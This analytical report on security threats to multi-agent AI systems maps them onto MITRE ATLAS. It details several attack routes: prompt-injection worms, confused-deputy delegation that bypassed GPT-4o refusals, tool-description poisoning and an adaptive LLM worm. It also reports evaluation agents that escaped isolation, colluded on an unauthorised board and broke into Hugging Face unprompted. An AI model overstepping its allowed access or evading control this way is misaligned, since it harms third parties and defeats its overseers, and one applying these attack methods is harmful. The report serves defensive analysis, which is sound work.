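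At the help desk, this suggests letting the planning agent read a labelled note but not order a records query while the note is in its context. But nearly every note starts with a customer's email, so applying the rule strictly would block most of the help desk's work, while relaxing it would let some attacks through. A compromise might allow the agent to look up the customer who opened the case but require approval for anyone else's record.

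In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented Morris II, an early demonstration of a worm that spreads through stored messages. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes its setting as a simulated company email system in which each mail program had a language model that searched old messages. The hostile text copied itself into new emails and extracted confidential data at each step. The worm's success depended on the model and on how the software retrieved messages. Its creators also built a filter that compared each generated email with the earlier correspondence, because a self-copying message resembles its source unusually closely.

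People can also carry hostile text between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies assistants that belong to different users, keep their own memories and are not connected to one another. A compromised assistant reproduces the hostile text in a document, its user sends the document to a colleague, and the colleague's assistant reads it. In the main experiments, the attack spread across many assistants through successive hand-offs. A company that monitored only the traffic between its agents would not detect this, and would have to act where an assistant opens a document, for example by preventing text from outside files from entering long-term memory.

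### Delegated permissions and the confused deputy

When one agent delegates a task to another, the receiver can have permissions that the sender lacks. The mail agent can't query the customer database, but it can influence the planning agent, which can give tasks to the records agent, which has access to the database. The attacker's request can therefore be carried out with the records agent's existing permissions, without the mail agent gaining any.

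This is the confused-deputy problem that David C warns of. Norm Hardy named it in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. A user with no access to those records named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler worked as its programmers intended, but it couldn't distinguish the user's permissions from its own.

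The records agent is in the same position when it receives a lookup order. It can verify that the order came from the planning agent, but the planning agent may be passing on a stranger's instruction. Stronger authentication between the agents would not help, because the planning agent did send the order.

Triedman and colleagues tested this on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. A user asks the system to open a web page or file. The content displays a false error message stating that the file can be read only by running it. The file-reading agent reports the error. The orchestrator, which decides which agent acts next, then tells a code-running agent to run the file. The code gives the attacker remote control of the machine. The researchers used three kinds of error message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination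 ten times. They also asked the systems directly to perform the malicious action.

| Model | Refused the direct request | Carried out the direct request | Ran the code in the web attack, by set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% | 58–90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 6% | 43–100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 37% | 14–88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 41% | 2–60% |

The GPT-4o results are the clearest evidence that passing a request through other agents can get around a model's refusals. The comparison is less informative for the Gemini models, which refused nothing even when asked directly.

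The paper's main result, an average success rate of 45 to 64 per cent for the web attack, doesn't match its detailed figures. The AutoGen averages for the web attack and for local files seem to have been swapped, because each set matches the other's model-by-model results. If the detailed figures are correct, the web attack's average success rates on AutoGen were between 67 and 77 per cent. The contrast between the attack and the direct request on GPT-4o remains whichever figures are correct.

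In several logged cases, one agent's caution failed to protect the system. In some CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent then executed it.

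Triedman and colleagues' attack fits the usual definition of indirect prompt injection, although they present it as different because three older injection templates succeeded in at most 1 per cent of runs. That figure shows that the older wording failed on these systems. The attack is new in that its text imitates a status report. Multi-agent systems rely on such reports to recover from real errors, so a developer can't tell the orchestrator to disregard them.

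Tying each agent's permissions to the original request would address the cause. The records agent could run each query with access only to the records of the customer whose case is open, whatever the planning agent asks for. David C's rule is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges, and this design extends the rule to the whole chain of agents. The software has to set the customer's identity from the login or the verified sender's address and pass it along with the task, because an attacker can choose the identity if an agent takes it from the text of an email.

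Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, point out that an approval screen may show one agent's general intention but hide the payment or database change that a later agent makes. They also note that when one agent prepares a command's inputs and another runs the command, the second may lack the context to check those inputs. At the help desk, an employee who approves "resolve billing complaint" hasn't necessarily approved an export of the customer table.

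### A common tool server or orchestrator

Several agents can depend on the same MCP server. Suppose the mail agent is allowed to update a tool description on the help desk's server, and an email causes it to add a hostile instruction. The next time the records agent starts, its software loads the new description during set-up, and the model reads it before any task. The attack has then moved from the mail agent to the records agent through the tool description. If an outsider tampers with the server directly, both agents are victims of tool poisoning, but the attack has not moved between them, and clearing the mail agent's memory would not help.

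The company could stop this by keeping an approved copy of every tool description and refusing to load any description that differs from its approved copy. It could also have agents that read outside email use a different server from agents that handle customer data. Neither measure depends on a model recognising hostile text.

An orchestrator is an even more valuable target because its job is to activate other agents. Brodt and colleagues describe a form of movement in which one agent corrupts the context of an application's orchestrator, which then runs another agent. The orchestrator accepts the corrupting text because it uses the agents' reports to choose the next step. An attacker who misleads the orchestrator doesn't have to manipulate each agent separately.

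Calling agents in a fixed order isn't enough to prevent an attack. One of the AutoGen set-ups did this, and the web attack still succeeded in 60 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Each agent could still read part of the others' history and act on it. A more useful restriction would limit which actions may follow which requests, so that a request to display a file could never lead to running it. Developers would lose some of the flexibility that makes these systems attractive, such as the orchestrator's ability to find another way when a step fails.

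*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested changes to the architecture more broadly, using 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. Four defences together reduced the average success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. This is encouraging, but it is only one system, and the average can hide a kind of attack that still works often, which an attacker would choose.

Experiments also tend to cover one part of a longer attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes combinations such as a malicious skill that alters an agent's stored state, recommends itself to other agents and spreads through their normal messages. Researchers have demonstrated the components, but the paper lists the complete combinations as unreported in real attacks. Demonstrating the parts separately doesn't show that the whole attack would work, because any step can fail.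 If five steps each succeeded 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all five would succeed in about 8 per cent of attempts.

### The help desk as a graph

Triedman and colleagues represent a multi-agent system as a directed graph, MAS = (*A*, *C*), where *A* is the set of agents and *C* the set of connections between them. An arrow from one agent to another means that the first can affect the second. At the help desk, the mail agent sends summaries to the planning agent, which sends tasks to the records agent, so an arrow runs from each sender to its recipient. Arrows in the opposite direction carry the results and the order to reply.

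Suppose a hostile email has a 0.4 chance of misleading the planning agent through the mail agent. Once that has happened, the chance that the planning agent misleads the records agent is 0.5. These numbers are invented for illustration. The chance that one attempt reaches the records is

0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Each attempt fails with probability 0.8. If ten attempts were independent, all of them would fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11, so at least one would reach the records with probability

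1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

A defence that stops four attacks in five may therefore offer little protection against someone who can send email for free. Similarly, if each attempt in the six-agent experiment had an independent 4.2 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 35 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent. Ten copies of an email go to the same model with the same instructions, so whatever made the first one fail will probably make the others fail too. In the extreme case, the attack always works on one help desk in five and never on the rest. The average chance of success is then 0.2, whether the attacker sends a help desk one email or ten.

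In experiments on AutoGen with one orchestrator, a malicious local file succeeded in 97 per cent of runs with GPT-4o and 3 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The average over all four models was 58 per cent. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. At the 3 per cent rate for Gemini 1.5 Flash, the chance would be only about 26 per cent.

The chance of eventual success may be higher or lower than 0.89, because attackers and defenders can both learn from failed attempts. A reply from the mail agent may reveal what it ignored, and the attacker can then change the wording. After three strange emails, someone may block the sender. Failed attempts may also leave notes in the shared store that make a later attempt easier or expose the attack.

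The two chances along the path may also be connected. If the planning and records agents use the same model, text that persuades one is more likely to persuade the other. A team should therefore measure the 0.5 using messages from a planning agent that has already been misled, because sending hostile text straight to the records agent would measure a different chance.

The simple graph also leaves out the shared store. If the records agent reads case notes, hostile text can reach it without passing through the planning agent. If this second path works with probability 0.1, independently of the first, the chance that at least one path works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Perfectly protecting the planning agent would reduce that chance only to 0.1. Limiting the records agent's queries would apply to both paths.

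### When an infection grows

An attacker who wants one customer's file needs one successful path. A self-copying attack can also grow, and whether it does depends on two averages. Let *c* be the number of other agents that an infected agent contacts while it can still pass the infection on, and *p* the chance of infecting each one. Every infected agent then produces on average

*R* = *c* × *p*

new infections. The infection tends to grow when *R* is greater than one and to die out when *R* is less than one.

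For example, if each infected email assistant in a large company contacts five others and infects each with probability 0.3, *R* is 1.5. The sixth round of infections would then add about 11 assistants on average. If a defence halves the chance of infection, *R* falls to 0.75, and an outbreak infects four assistants on average, including the first.

The condition describes an average, so an infection can die out by chance even when *R* is above one. In the example, the first assistant infects nobody about 17 per cent of the time. The condition also assumes that most contacts are still uninfected. Growth slows as fewer uninfected agents remain, and at a help desk with three agents it stops almost immediately.

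Lee and Tiwari observed this pattern in simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. On average, the infection reached everyone in 4.7 turns in the smallest town and about 10.7 in the largest. If each agent talks to one partner per turn, the number infected can at most double each turn, so even the fastest possible spread would take four turns for 10 agents and six for 50. The researchers let the hostile text override the agents' original instructions, which favoured the attacker.

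Memory determined whether the infection survived. Each agent recalled its three highest-ranked memories, which were ranked partly by an importance score from 1 to 10 that the model assigned. GPT-4o gave the hostile text an average score of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. When the researchers added a request for the highest score, GPT-4o gave it 10 every time, and the infection spread to the whole town. Agents that remembered the text could pass it on in more conversations, which raised *c*. A developer could therefore reduce spread by changing how memory works, for example by ranking memories without using scores from a model that reads the hostile text.

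Brodt and colleagues write that movement between devices changes the infection rate per malicious action from 1:1 to 1:*n*, meaning that one action by the attacker can affect many victims. This ratio doesn't measure whether the attack spreads further from those victims. An email that reaches 50 assistants and is never copied has 50 potential victims but an *R* of zero. An attack with a low *R* can still reach the one agent that holds the customer database. A company should therefore estimate *R* for widely connected assistants and, for a system like the help desk, the chance that an attack reaches particular data.

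Averages also don't show which components have unusually many connections. An orchestrator or a shared tool server may reach every agent in a system, while most agents reach only one or two. Protecting those few components can lower *R* more than making a small improvement to every agent.

### What ATLAS places under Lateral Movement

In the July 2026 file, MITRE assigns three techniques to Lateral Movement, with four sub-techniques between them. One is T0091, which covers stolen tokens and cookies. Another is Phishing (T0052), which covers deceptive messages, including those that use deepfakes or a language model. MITRE describes phishing as an attack on people, so the technique would fit a hijacked mail agent that writes to an employee, but not one that misleads the planning agent.

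AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053) comes closest to describing movement between agents. It covers attackers' use of their access to an agent to call its tools, including tools that ordinary users can't reach. MITRE also places it under Execution and Privilege Escalation. In July, MITRE extended the description to include agents that open other applications through special links, so it now covers much of the movement between applications on one device.

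Whether T0053 covers movement between agents depends on how the developer connected them. Some systems present one agent to another as a tool. If the planning agent calls the records agent this way, an analyst can reasonably record the attacker's task as a tool invocation. If the software instead places the task in the records agent's context, there is no tool call between them and T0053 doesn't fit, even though the attacker has done the same thing.

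ATLAS describes much of the rest, but under other tactics.

| Route | Closest ATLAS entries | Tactics in ATLAS | What the entries leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted message | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001); LLM Prompt Self-Replication (T0061) | Execution; Persistence | False reports without instructions, and the second agent's reliance on the first |
| Shared memory or documents | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (T0080.000); RAG Poisoning (T0070); AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099) | Persistence | That one agent wrote the text and another acted on it |
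| Delegated permissions | AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053) | Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement | Delegation without a tool call |
| A common tool server | AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110); Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) | Persistence; T0081 also under Defense Evasion | Use of one agent to reach others through the server |
| A common orchestrator | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001) | Execution | The orchestrator's power to activate other agents |
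| A stolen credential, for comparison | Use Alternate Authentication Material (T0091) | Lateral Movement | Nothing essential |

T0061 has the oddest placement. MITRE writes in its description that the text can "propagate to other LLMs", but assigns the technique only to Persistence. A team that filtered the catalogue for Lateral Movement would miss the entry that best describes Prompt Infection and Morris II.

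Other frameworks may have similar gaps. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks, including ATLAS, against 193 threats to multi-agent systems and found that none covered a majority of the threats in any category. They also report that the best framework, from the security non-profit OWASP, covered 65.3 per cent overall. These findings appear to conflict unless they measure coverage differently. A language model generated the initial list of threats and one certified professional carried out the first review, so the scores are weak evidence about any particular framework.

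If an email gets the help desk to leak another customer's record, an analyst using the July file could record how the text arrived (T0093), the injection (T0051.001), any poisoned note in the store (T0080.000), the records query (T0085.001) and the reply that carried the data out (T0086). The file has no separate entry for the step from the mail agent to the planning agent, and it has one for the step from the planning agent to the records agent only if the software treats the records agent as a tool.

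## When the intruder is itself an agent

In every attack on the help desk so far, a person outside the company misled the agents to get something. ATT&CK and ATLAS both assume such an adversary, who has a goal and acts on a target. An agent can differ from this adversary in three ways. A criminal could send their own agent to break into the customer database. An outsider could hijack the records agent by email, as in the earlier examples. Or the records agent could export the whole customer table, without being asked, because that looked like the quickest way to close a billing case. The hijacked agent and the agent that acted unprompted could leave identical queries in the database log.

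### Agents that attackers direct

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group the company calls GTG-1002. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. It manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into doing most of the work, from reconnaissance to data staging (gathering data in one place before removing it). Anthropic attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

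Accounts of the case say Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but they differ on what that figure measures. SecureWorld applies it to the intrusion lifecycle, and VentureBeat to tactical operations. An agent can send far more requests than a person, so if the figure counts individual actions, people could have made every important decision and still account for only a tenth of the total. Either way, GTG-1002 was a human group with a goal, so its campaign fits the usual picture of an attack quite well. An analyst can record the group as the adversary, the agent as its tool, and each action under the technique that would apply if a person had typed the commands.

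In October 2026 MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to ATT&CK version 20 as a campaign, its term for a set of related intrusions. VentureBeat describes what is probably the same breach, in which the attackers used Claude. Gambit Security discovered it while testing new ways of hunting for intruders. VentureBeat writes that unknown people now have the records of 195 million taxpayers. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so the figure is presumably the number of records rather than of living people.

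Version 20 also includes what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques for company networks, which presumably means attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. There are probably few of them, since this part of the catalogue grew by only five techniques and four sub-techniques between April and October. The biggest changes that MITRE lists for version 19, released in April, were the split of Defense Evasion and additions for industrial control systems and mobile devices, with no mention of AI.

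Anthropic has also used ATT&CK to map 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 (*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026). Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) write in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the results challenge the assumption that technical sophistication or breadth of techniques shows how much risk an attacker poses. This is plausible, because an agent can use techniques that its operator doesn't understand, so a long list of techniques may reflect the model's knowledge more than the person's skill. But the sample leaves out attackers whom Anthropic didn't notice or who used another company's model.

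ATLAS's Deploy AI Agent (T0103) applies only when the attacker's agent runs inside the victim's environment. If the agent runs on the attacker's computers and reaches into the victim's network from there, the victim sees a remote intrusion, which ATT&CK already describes in detail.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Like earlier worms, WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, carried a fixed set of exploits, so patching those flaws was enough to stop it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built and tested a worm that uses a language model to work out an attack for each machine it finds.

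The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, and it needs only one graphics processor. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable processor, it installs a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on smaller devices send their queries to those machines. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts after the Mexican breach, but no AI company could stop this worm that way.

Guan and colleagues think that models of this size, which earlier researchers had dismissed as too weak for such attacks, mainly lack technical knowledge, which surrounding software can supply at each step. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 Linux, Windows and internet-connected devices to which they had given common real-world vulnerabilities. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied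 itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies had seven generations. The worm also exploited three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended, using published advisories that it read during the run.

The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70 per cent. The 73.8 per cent figure equals 23.1 divided by 31.3, so it seems to be a share of the vulnerabilities the worm identified. The paper's figure for copying, 61.8 per cent of the network, is correct.

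These rates are weak evidence of how the worm would perform on a well-maintained network, because the researchers chose and planted the weaknesses themselves. They also gave the worm no means of concealment, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could survive a week on a monitored network. Outsiders can't yet repeat the work because the researchers withheld parts of the design to avoid helping criminals. The paper was still under peer review when they released it. Their claim that self-spreading AI attackers are "a present capability" is fair if it means that one now works in a laboratory.

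Such a worm would mainly weaken defences that rely on attackers repeating themselves. Lockheed Martin's team blocked its third hostile email because the attackers had reused an internet address and a backdoor. A worm that composes a new attack for every machine gives defenders fewer repeated details. But its techniques remain ordinary. It exploits a known weakness, gains administrator rights and copies files to the next machine, so ATT&CK should describe it better than a list of known malicious files would. Some traces would also recur, since the worm can't spread its reasoning without copying a language model, which is a large file.

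### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking abilities and had meant to keep them off the internet. Nobody had told them to attack the platform. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026.

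METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR inferred that the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, gives a different explanation, taken from *MIT Technology Review*. It says the agents were looking for solutions to problems they had failed to solve, and that OpenAI's researchers blamed training that had rewarded this behaviour. METR's explanation deserves more weight because it comes from a direct investigation.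 But both could be partly right, since the 700 agents may not all have had the same aim, and anything they wrote about their reasons is imperfect evidence, as all written reasoning is.

Events like this seem to be rare. Lebanon24 reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500, though that count covers only incidents the laboratory noticed. The low rate is only partly reassuring because laboratories run so many evaluations and a single incident can involve hundreds of agents.

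### How NIST separates the cases

On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published voluntary guidance they had written together for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

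NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. The agencies count actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, and don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. They also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

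The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to have been a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. Other control incidents involve no hacking, such as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment.

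At the help desk, an unprompted export of the customer table could be a control incident, while the same export after a hostile email would not be. BeyondTrust objects in its article that the two cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because an agent's intent is usually unknown while an incident is under way. Investigators have an identity, its permissions and a log of actions. BeyondTrust sells identity security and so has a commercial reason to stress this, but the objection is sound, because the company running the help desk would have to find and read the hostile email before it could classify the export.

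Attacks by groups of agents can also be hard to classify. If one agent posts a plan of attack on a message board and hundreds of others follow it, the agencies would probably treat the whole group's actions as uninstructed, because the plan came from neither the operator nor an outside adversary. But someone who examined only one of the agents that followed the plan would find a message telling it to attack, much as in a prompt injection.

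Before the October guidance came out, Anthropic and Microsoft both wrote in comments to NIST that federal law and NIST's incident guide don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to a summary of the comments by the Technology Policy Institute (2026). The federal definition covers events that endanger a system or its information "without lawful authority". An authorised agent arguably has that authority. The definition also covers violations of law or of security and acceptable-use policies, so it would still include an agent that broke a written rule. This leaves a gap for agents that do harm without breaking a written rule, which the October guidance narrows by including "implicit" policies.

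NIST also intends to separate the causes in its later guidance. At a workshop in May 2026, it proposed one stream of work on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering an incident guide with a Part A for cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. At the same workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, grouped deliberate attacks and unintentional failures under the term "AI incident".

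MITRE doesn't take a position on the question in its notes on the 2026 ATT&CK releases. It describes the additions in version 20 as coverage of "recent adversary activity and tradecraft", and its summary highlights the Mexican breach but not the one at Hugging Face. Others have asked for a wider scope. In comments to NIST, Lockheed Martin and the advocacy group AI Policy Network asked for ATLAS to be extended. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told NIST that security guidance should start from agents' own misbehaviour in tests, such as resisting shutdown, copying themselves and colluding.

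### Whether a catalogue should include agents without an attacker

The first reason to include the break-in in attack catalogues is that Hugging Face presumably had to handle it like any other. Between 16 and 20 July, it would have needed to find the way in, revoke credentials and check for anything the intruder had left behind. ATT&CK's techniques were as useful for this as they would have been against a criminal. Leaving the event out because it had no human attacker would also discard evidence about what capable agents do on a real network.

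Preparation is also similar whether an agent is hijacked or acts unprompted. NIST, NSA and CISA advise laboratories to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, as a company would when planning for a skilled intruder. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in NIST's May workshop noted that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many connected services. They called for containing the agent based on its permissions and revoking its credentials. Both measures would help in either case.

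There are precedents for disregarding malice. The US Government Accountability Office's definition of a cyber incident covers certain events "whether resulting from malicious activity or not" (Control Global, *Issues with Identifying Control System Cyber Incidents*, 2024). That definition is for counting incidents, though, and a catalogue of adversary behaviour has a narrower purpose. ATLAS is a closer precedent because it already includes demonstrations by security researchers, who mean no harm to the companies they test.

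One argument against including such cases is that defenders use an intruder's intent to predict what it will do next. A thief who has reached the customer database will probably try to get the data out, so the company can monitor outbound traffic. An agent trying to understand a scoring program could go wherever it might find information about that program, including systems with nothing worth stealing. Analysts could still assign tactics according to what each action achieved, but the list would be less useful for predicting the agent's next step.

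Attribution is also less useful. ATT&CK tracks groups because attackers tend to keep their habits. But a model's behavior can change with further training or new instructions, and the same model may run in thousands of products. A defender would learn little about the next incident from an entry that listed OpenAI's agents among the hacking groups, and readers might infer that the company had ordered the attack.

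The remedies differ most, because operators can shut down and rebuild an agent but not a criminal group. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the steps for operators in the October guidance. They should shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and check whether those took part. Before restarting, they should rebuild from verified copies of the model and its software, and test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect in future. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, go further and treat the failure of human oversight over an autonomous AI as a matter for emergency planning.

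These remedies are available only to the organisation that runs the agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The criticism is partly fair, since the agencies wrote the guidance mainly for laboratories. The agencies do ask operators to notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' responders. But the guidance is voluntary, so victims can't rely on getting those records.

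The arguments for inclusion concern what an intruder does, and the objections concern why it acted and who can stop it. MITRE could accommodate both by leaving the techniques as they are and recording the cause of each incident in a separate field of its case study. The field would need an "unknown" value, because most investigations begin before the cause is known.

| Cause | What to record besides the techniques | First repair |
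|---|---|---|
| A person directs an agent | The person or group, with the agent as a tool | Shut out the intruder and revoke stolen credentials |
| An attacker hijacks the company's own agent | The hostile text and where it came from | Remove the text and whatever it changed in memory or configuration |
| No attacker | The agent's task, instructions and model version | Stop the agent, then change the permissions or instructions that allowed the action |
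| Unknown | The agent's identity, permissions and actions | Suspend the agent and its credentials while investigators read its context |

With this change, Demonstrated would be a better ATLAS maturity label than Realized for techniques seen only in a laboratory's runaway evaluation. If MITRE labelled them Realized, a security team could no longer use that label to find out what criminals are doing.

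The help desk's analyst could record the query that exported the customer table under T0085.001 straight away and mark the cause as unknown. If the agent's context turned out to contain a hostile email, the analyst would change the cause to a hijack and add the entries for the email and the injection. If it contained only an ordinary complaint, the technique would stay the same, and the company would look at why the records agent had permission to export the table.

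## New tactics or new techniques

The July 2026 edition of ATLAS has no technique for changing an agent's goal or plan, and none specifically for misleading one agent through another. MITRE could fill these gaps in several ways, some of which would require people to retag detection rules and incident reports they have already tagged with ATLAS numbers.

### Four ways to extend ATLAS

MITRE could add a tactic, which means a new column in the matrix. A team that charts the attacks it can detect would notice an empty column immediately, but could easily overlook the single blank cell left by a technique it can't detect.

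MITRE could instead add techniques under the existing tactics, as it has done for agents since September 2025. It did the same in ATT&CK version 20, adding AI-focused techniques for company networks and leaving the number of tactics at 15.

Adding labels would change ATLAS even less. ATLAS already labels its techniques by platform, and MITRE sorts its countermeasures by type (policy, conventional security or AI-specific) and by the project phase in which they apply. Another label could show which part of an agent an attack changes, such as its memory, plan or tools. Analysts could then filter for attacks on reasoning across the matrix.

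Finally, MITRE could publish a separate catalogue for agents, as it has for industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and factories. The matrix for these systems has 12 tactics. Ten resemble the tactics for company networks, and two have no counterpart there. Inhibit Response Function, with 14 techniques, covers attempts to stop safety systems and operators from responding to a dangerous state. Impair Process Control, with five techniques, covers attempts to disrupt the physical process.

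A separate catalogue suits factories better than it would suit agents. An attack on the three-agent help desk might start with an email, pass through two agents and end with an outsider using a stolen database key. An analyst would need the agent catalogue, ATLAS and ATT&CK to describe it. MITRE also mapped four attacks on OpenClaw to nine existing tactics, although none of those attacks involved one agent misleading another.

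### Tests for a new tactic

Four tests follow from the definition of a tactic as an attacker's immediate goal, and from what security teams use tactics for.

A new tactic should have a distinct goal that an analyst can state without naming a method and that attackers can reach in more than one way. "Stay on the system after a restart" is such a goal, but "get the agent to read a hostile email" is a method. The goal can serve a further purpose. Attackers don't break into a network just to persist there, but Persistence is a useful tactic because they take separate steps to achieve it.

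The tactic also needs clear boundaries, so that two analysts who read the same incident report would usually put the same step in it.

There should be evidence that attackers, or at least researchers working on realistic systems, have taken this step. MITRE may have followed a similar rule in the past. According to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), ATLAS then had 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK. ATT&CK had exactly 14 tactics for company networks at the time, so MITRE must have imported them all. But the July 2026 file dates only 12 of today's tactics to January 2022 or earlier. It dates Privilege Escalation and Credential Access to October 2023, Command and Control to April 2024, and Lateral Movement to October 2025. MITRE therefore seems to have dropped these four tactics and brought them back later, perhaps as it collected AI cases that needed them, though the file gives no reasons.

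Lastly, a new tactic should change which records defenders collect, whom they involve or how they respond. The split between data collection and exfiltration passes this test.

A proposed tactic that lacks a distinct goal or clear boundaries is probably a bad idea, even if there are many cases of it. If it has both but too few cases, MITRE can wait for more before adding it.

### Is manipulated reasoning a tactic?

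There is a serious argument for treating manipulated reasoning as a new tactic. An attacker who changes how the planning agent interprets its job gains influence over every later case, perhaps before deciding how to use it. ATLAS has a sub-technique, Local AI Agent (T0112.000), for attacks on agents that run on a user's own machine. MITRE notes there that whoever controls an agent's behaviour effectively has the agent's access. Criminals already sell access to company networks, and they could sell control of an agent in the same way. The goal of making the agent decide in the attacker's favour is also easy to state without specifying a method, and an attacker could achieve it through a hostile email, a false memory or an edited plan.

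Sometimes an attacker only wants to change the agent's decision. Patlan and colleagues got a web agent to recommend an attacker's product, and the attack needed no later theft to succeed.

However, ATLAS already has tactics for most of these situations. The product recommendation fits Impact, which includes business processes that look fine but that an attacker has altered for their own benefit. Lasting control over an agent fits Persistence, and sending it new orders fits Command and Control. In the remaining case, an attacker changes an agent's plan to get something else, such as a refund. A stolen login would serve that attacker equally well, so changing the plan is a technique rather than a tactic.

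Execution is the existing tactic that fits badly, because an email that redirects the planning agent may contain no code. MITRE could fix this by extending the definition to include instructions that a model follows.

It would also be hard to decide which attacks belong in a reasoning tactic. Almost every attack on an agent influences one of its decisions, so the tactic could include prompt injection, memory poisoning, false documents and malicious tool descriptions, and exclude little besides stolen credentials and tools with malicious code. Truong-Le and colleagues' narrower rule counts an order to change task as prompt injection, so it would exclude one of the most obvious ways to manipulate an agent's goal. A broader rule would require analysts to judge what changed inside the model, which they can't observe.

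The evidence is also limited, since Truong-Le and colleagues found few attacks on goals or planning. In the Freysa theft, someone outside a laboratory persuaded an agent to make a costly decision, but the persuasion led directly to the payment. A defender would have learned little more from a separate tactic for the persuasion than from the label "prompt injection".

Manipulated reasoning does need different defences, but they depend on the method used. A filter may catch an injected command, a phone call can expose a false bank account, and a comparison with the planner's original output can reveal an edited plan. The help desk couldn't work out which records to keep from a single tactic covering all three.

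A new technique would do this better than a new tactic. MITRE could add one for changing an agent's goal or plan, with sub-techniques for a goal that changes during a task and for edits to a stored plan. It could list the technique under Execution and, where the change lasts, under Persistence. The case for a tactic would be much stronger if investigators found criminals trading control of agents, or holding it for weeks before deciding how to use it.

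### Does movement between agents need its own tactic?

ATLAS's definition of Lateral Movement already covers the goal of moving between agents. An attacker who misleads a planning agent to reach a records agent has the same goal as an intruder who steals a token to reach a database.

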